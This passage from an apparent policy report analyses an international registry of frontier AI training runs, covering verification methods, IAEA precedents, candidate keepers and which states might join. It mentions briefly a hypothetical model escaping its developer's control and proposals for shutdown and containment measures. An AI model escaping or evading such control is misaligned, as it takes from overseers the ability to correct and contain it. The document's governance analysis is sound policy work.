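Harack, Trager and colleagues give the broadest assessment in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study published in July 2025. Of the kinds of agreement they rate, the closest to a complete registry is one to regulate what data centres compute, since states would need to know what every declared cluster was doing. They judge that states could not verify such an agreement today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, namely that developers can spread training across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret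 work.

States can already use satellites and intelligence to learn the "broad shape" of a rival's investment in chips and power, and they could start tracking chips more closely. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources as highly feasible within a year. But Harack and colleagues consider checks that depend on people less suitable as the main support for an agreement. Baker and colleagues include three such checks in their six "layers" of verification, but call the checks' effectiveness unclear.

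Continuous checks inside data centres need more research. Harack and colleagues propose monitoring devices and a neutral data centre, secured by both sides, that could test secret code without revealing it to either. They think the devices might take as little as several months to design and install, compared with several years for new features in the chips themselves. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, noting that precise checks might need a sensor for every chip, or millions in total, and that experts would first have to try to defeat the designs.

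Recent experiments support the cautious view. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that in the worst case, power measurements alone could not exclude hidden work equal to 116 per cent of a machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format.) When inspectors could re-run the declared work and other restrictions also helped them, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent. The experiments used an older chip, the A100. If the 5.9 per cent figure also applied to the 200,000 H100s, about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP could still be hidden, more than the unexplained part in the example.

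Small runs will probably remain unverifiable. Baker and colleagues cover only work that takes thousands of chips several months. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so their methods might work for a registry that uses the EU's threshold, but they would not work for the much lower thresholds for runs and clusters in MIRI's draft treaty. Harack and colleagues also expect detailed rules on AI weapons to stay difficult to verify, even after five years of work.

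### Is an unverified registry worth having?

One argument for starting a registry before anyone can check it is that declarations give later inspectors something to test. In 1993 the IAEA found an anomaly that made it doubt North Korea's first report on its nuclear material. Without that report, the IAEA would have had no claim to compare with its findings. Similarly, inspectors can re-run AI work to check it only if someone has declared it, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites this as one way declarations make verification easier. Each year of delay adds chips whose history someone would later have to reconstruct. An early start would also let companies get used to keeping the necessary records, and officials to reading them.

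But a baseline helps only if it is complete. In the same 2026 experiments, a monitor compared a chip's activity with recordings of declared work. The check worked when the recordings included every declared type of work, but failed when one was missing, in one case without any sign that something was wrong. Similarly, a state that left 7,000 chips out of its first declaration could submit accounts that balanced every year afterwards.

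Critics can also argue that an unverified registry burdens honest states and gives everyone else unfounded reassurance. Before 1991 the IAEA tended to concentrate its inspections in countries with the most declared facilities, so Germany and Japan received many and Iraq relatively few. Clean reports on Iraq's declared sites gave other governments a false picture. *Controlling the Bomb*, from the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, advised the United States not to rely exclusively on the IAEA. A state that honestly registered its AI training runs would likewise reveal its capacity to rivals that might reveal much less.

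The IAEA now reduces the risk of false assurance by drawing two different conclusions. For 2025, it concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of the 138 states with both a comprehensive agreement and the Additional Protocol, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report. For the other 63, it drew that conclusion only about declared material. The IAEA had also reached the broader conclusion for 75 states the year before, so even an experienced agency makes slow progress on completeness.

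An AI registry could copy this distinction by marking each state's record as unchecked, checked for correctness, or searched for omissions. Almost every record would be unchecked at first. An unchecked record is enough for an official who wants to know whom to call after an incident, but a government should give it very little weight when deciding whether to halt its own training runs because a rival appears to have halted.

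## Who could keep the registry, and would the leading AI states take part?

Governments do not appear to have asked for a registry of models or training runs in any of their main statements about frontier AI in autumn 2026. In several, they did ask for things that a registry would support, such as common standards, verification and early warning. But the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, did not sign the multinational statements, and no organisation that both belong to has a mandate to keep a registry.

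### What governments have asked for

The broadest request came from Norway and Finland. On 21 September, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and President Alexander Stubb launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the UN in New York. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want UN members to consider a new international body that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

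The Call doesn't mention registering models or training runs. It also leaves the thresholds undefined, creates no agency and binds nobody, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). It could still lead to a registry, because states can't meet about a dangerous model unless somebody tells them it exists. Støre compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), and IAEA inspectors start from what states declare. But a body that relies on capability thresholds might not hear about a training run until it was over.

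The list that Stubb's office published on 21 September has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have joined by then, since the statement was open to new signatures, or she may have counted Finland twice. The 20 countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc names the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among those that had not signed.

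Seven weeks later, France, the United Kingdom and Japan signed a different text, organised by President Emmanuel Macron. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, named six countries, without Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, perhaps because they signed too late for her report. Five countries signed both texts, so the published lists cover 24 countries and the Commission. South Korea, which already has a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, is on neither list.

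The Paris declaration doesn't mention registering models or training runs either, but its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a public repository, using a standard format. A model would therefore appear there only after someone had tested it, and training runs would not have their own entries. The developers also promised to have ways to shut down their models during training and internal use. They evidently accept that a model can be dangerous before release, but they didn't promise to tell anyone when training begins.

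Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to the contents of the AI safety declaration that Canada joined, but he told Global News that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). The OECD's experience supports him, since more than a third of the organisations that reported to it voluntarily in 2025 had not reported again by the end of November 2026.

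The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, but his government didn't sign. Its most prominent safety agreement with companies is the White House accord of 29 September, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists four voluntary commitments. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team oversee that work, pay for outside assessments, and give the results to an independent committee of the board. None of these commitments creates a registry, and the government might never see the results because they would go to the company's own directors. According to the accord, it may later make sense to turn the commitments into law.

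The United States and China have agreed on a dialogue about "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to compare how they test models before release. He did not mention registering models or training runs in the remarks reported by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that there was still no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

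In an October open letter, around 400 scientists from 34 countries proposed an international body that would keep a registry of security incidents, not training runs, and set standards for containing AI systems with strong cyberattack abilities, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The registry would cover the July attack on Hugging Face, but not a training run that produced an equally capable model without incident.

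### The possible keepers

The registry's keeper needs a mandate from states, staff who can spot implausible filings, and a way to protect secrets. A registry without China or the United States would leave out much of what the other country most wants to know.

| Possible keeper | Mandate | Members | Technical staff | Ability to hold secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New UN institution | None until states create it | Potentially all 193 UN members | Would have to recruit them | Could copy the IAEA's rules, but would start without a record |
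| Network of AI safety institutes | Comparing evaluation methods and results | Nine countries and the EU in 2024, without China | Strong in some institutes | Some institutes already test unreleased models |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Cooperation on AI development and rules, as China proposed it | Led by China; the United States is unlikely to join | Unclear | Western states would probably not trust it |
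| US-China channel | Alerts about serious incidents | Two | Not announced by mid-November | Each side would hold the other's notices |
| Industry-funded standards body | Whatever companies or legislators give it | Companies that join | Could afford good engineers | Depends on its independence from its funders |

#### A new UN institution

A UN institution would have the best claim to represent everyone. Secretary-General António Guterres has urged member states to explore creating one, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The UN already keeps a similar register of satellites, although it doesn't check the entries.

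The drawback is that setting up a new institution takes years. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it came into being in July 1957. At that pace, an institution that governments proposed in January 2027 would open in the second half of 2030. If better algorithms kept cutting the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, as MIRI assumes, it would by then be about a fiftieth of its January 2027 level. A threshold that diplomats chose at the start would be badly out of date before the registry received its first declaration.

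The UN's new scientific panel on AI, which published a brief on the loss of human control in September, could advise the institution on thresholds. The panel would be a poor place to keep the registry, because it reviews evidence and has no reason to hold confidential plans.

#### The AI safety institutes

The safety institutes already have staff who understand frontier models. Their network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the signatories in Paris recognised that it could make evaluations easier to compare. But each institute answers to its own government, and the network could not receive declarations of training runs until its members set up a joint office or chose one institute to act for the others.

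Even close allies limit what they share. According to CNA, the Trump administration had blocked American labs from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, and lifted the block only on 11 October. The administration would probably be even slower to send plans for future models to nine other members.

Arrangements between fewer countries are easier to reach. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, British and Norwegian ministers agreed on 12 November to explore exchanging knowledge about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The statement does not provide for registering models or runs, but officials who regularly discuss new models could agree on a common form for describing them. Japan might prefer this approach to a central office. After the Paris meeting, its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, emphasised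 that countries could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The organisation that China's premier proposed in July 2025 would probably be based in Shanghai. China presented it largely as a way to help developing countries share in the benefits of AI. This aim could attract governments that think Western safety institutes have ignored them. China would also be a member from the start.

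American officials would not send sensitive filings, such as the dates of unreleased training runs, to the organisation's office in Shanghai, and Chinese officials would not send theirs to an office in Washington. The organisation could more easily keep a public directory of released models, which would contain few secrets.

#### A channel between the United States and China

The two governments could exchange notices without a central office. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any strategic ballistic missile. Each notice gave the planned date, launch area and impact area, but nothing about the missile's design. Each country staffed its own centre for sending and receiving the notices.

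A notice about a training run could be just as short, with a number for the run, its starting date and a range for the planned FLOP. Each government would keep the notices it sent and received, and the two matching files would be the registry. The notices would also make the alert channel more useful. If China warned that an unreleased model had escaped its developer's control, American officials could look up the run that produced it and see roughly how large the run was.

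Simple notices may also survive a crisis better than detailed ones. When Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, it stopped the treaty's regular data exchanges but said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. The precedent is weaker for AI, though, because neither government could check a notice about a training run as easily as one about a missile launch, which satellites can detect whether or not anyone has announced it.

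#### An industry-funded body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body for AI. Such a body could start quickly and pay salaries that a UN agency can't match. The signatories of the White House accord have already agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so a permanent office would be a natural next step.

One concern is that companies would be paying for their own supervisor. FINRA, a private body funded by American brokerage firms, offers a partial answer. It registers brokers and can fine them or expel them from the industry. It has this power because the law requires most firms that deal with the public to join and a government agency supervises its work. A body without similar backing would resemble the OECD's voluntary framework, in which a company risks little by failing to report.

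Even a strong industry body would know only about its members' training runs. Chinese developers might not join, and government laboratories almost certainly wouldn't. Competitors that share plans for future models also risk breaking competition law. The Center for AI Safety mentions a lawsuit that accuses four American developers of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. A registry would carry less legal risk if its staff could see every entry but each member company could see only its own.

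### What Washington and Beijing would gain and lose

For the United States, the main attraction would be information about Chinese training runs that its intelligence agencies miss or can't confirm. The drawback is that the United States has more to reveal than any other country. The Chinese government already knows that American companies train very large models, but it may not know when the next run will start or how large it will be.

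Trump has said he is reluctant to add new guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership. This is more an argument against limits on training than against a registration form that takes a day to fill in. But officials who think their country is ahead in AI have little reason to disclose its progress to a rival, and they may suspect that registration will lead to limits.

Some of the pressure in the other direction comes from AI companies' employees. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that staff at rival companies had jointly urged the US government to support an international effort to build tools for "pacing" AI development, though they didn't ask any company to slow down yet. A registry would be one of the simplest such tools, and governments can't agree on a pace if they don't know how fast anyone is developing AI.

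American law creates two further difficulties. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Without the Senate's approval, the president could still agree to exchange notices, but a successor could end the exchange as easily as Trump ended Biden's reporting rules. Until Congress requires companies to file reports, the federal government would also have to rely on what they choose to tell it.

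China faces a different balance of risks. It would probably receive more notices than it sent, because American companies do more of the largest training runs. A bilateral agreement with the United States would also treat China as an equal and let it help write the rules, whereas it would join the Western institutes' network as a latecomer.

But a register of clusters could reveal which AI chips China had obtained despite American export controls. If China listed the type and serial number of every chip, as MIRI's draft treaty would require where possible, American officials could try to trace the sellers. China would therefore have good reason to accept a register of runs but refuse one of clusters, or to declare only each cluster's total capacity. Inspectors could then not compare its chips with the manufacturers' sales records, and the United States would trust the declarations less.

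Both governments might also want to leave military training runs out of the registry. Each would then still have to guess about the runs that worried it most. An honest exchange of information about commercial runs could make guessing a little easier, because it would show how much of the other country's known computing power was being used for those runs.

Neither country is likely to accept a full registry with inspections in the next few years. A brief notice of commercial training runs is more plausible, because it would require little of each side and either could stop at any time. But because either could stop, neither should rely on it heavily.

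### Brussels and countries without frontier developers

The EU would give up less by joining than the United States or China would. It has few frontier developers, and its AI Act already requires them to notify the Commission. It could also use an international registry to learn about foreign runs before their developers decided whether to sell in Europe.

EU officials seem to differ in their interest in new arrangements. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the Call in September. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems. The two positions are compatible if the Commission thinks its own law is adequate and other countries need to catch up. But an EU with this view might see an international registry mainly as duplicate paperwork for its companies, or fear that a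 weaker global standard would undermine its own.

The EU also couldn't declare every training run on behalf of its members, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. If France trained a model for its army, France itself would have to declare it, so the registry would need both the EU and its members as parties.

Membership would be easy for a country such as Kenya, which signed the Call. It could submit an empty declaration once a year, as some states do under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in return might receive warnings about models that criminals could use against its banks or hospitals. The signatories of the Call want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. For most countries, that access is probably worth more than access to a list of training runs that their officials cannot assess.

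These countries also have reasons to hesitate. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections, and in return the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful technology and negotiate towards disarmament. Many of the states without nuclear weapons think the nuclear powers have not kept these promises. If an AI registry came with limits on large runs, it could similarly protect the companies that were already ahead. Their governments would be wise to ask for help with AI before they join, while the richer members still want their signatures.

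Countries that rent out data centres are in a more awkward position, because if they joined they could lose customers to a neighbour that stayed outside the registry. The United Arab Emirates, which signed the Call, and Malaysia, which would have to declare the British company's run in the earlier example, both face this risk. Joining would be much easier for them if the United States had already joined, because American companies could then not avoid declaration by moving their runs to another country.

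### Two countries, a club or everyone?

Epoch AI's 2025 data on large AI clusters give a rough idea of how much each kind of agreement would cover. About 75 per cent of the computing power in the data was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI computing power, and companies have since built many more clusters, so the true shares could be quite different.

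If developers carried out 20 training runs above 10^26 FLOP in a year, distributed among countries in the same way, the United States would host 15, China three, and other countries two.

| Agreement | Runs on members' territory | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 18 of 20 (90%) | Runs in other countries, including those by American and Chinese companies |
| Willing states without either | 2 of 20 (10%) | Almost every internal model |
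| Willing states with the United States | Up to 17 of 20 (85%) | China |
| Universal treaty | 20 of 20 | Runs that a member hides, and every run before the treaty takes effect |

An exchange of notices between the United States and China would cover the most training runs for the least negotiation. If the two countries also declared the runs their companies carried out abroad, they could cover most of the remaining ones. Other countries, such as France or India, might learn that the exchange existed but would have no right to read the notices.

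The table understates what a club of willing states could learn, because companies that want to sell in Europe have to notify the Commission no matter where they train. If 12 of the 15 American runs and one of the three Chinese runs led to models on sale in Europe, the club could know about 15 of the 20 runs. The other five, three American and two Chinese, would probably be for internal or military use, and a rival would worry about those more than about a new chatbot. The Commission would still need confidentiality agreements before it could share the notifications with the other members.

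A universal treaty would in principle have the widest coverage, but it would take the longest to establish. Diplomats spent about twelve years negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect four years after it opened for signature. Wide membership would still be valuable, because if only 30 countries belonged, a developer could take its next run to a 31st. A rule that members sell advanced chips only to other members, similar to the one Belfield proposes, would do much to prevent this, provided that the United States supported it.

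The three approaches are compatible. The United States and China could start by giving notice of their largest commercial runs. Meanwhile, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and others could agree on a common form and share the filings they already receive. If both groups used the same run numbers and the same method of counting FLOP, a later treaty could combine the two sets of records without starting again.

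The G20 is the most convenient place to bring the United States, China and the EU together, because all three are members. The Straits Times reported that Trump and Xi were expected to meet at its summit in Miami in December 2026. The United Kingdom takes over the presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement. The G20 has no permanent secretariat, so it could agree to create a registry but would have to ask another organisation to keep it.
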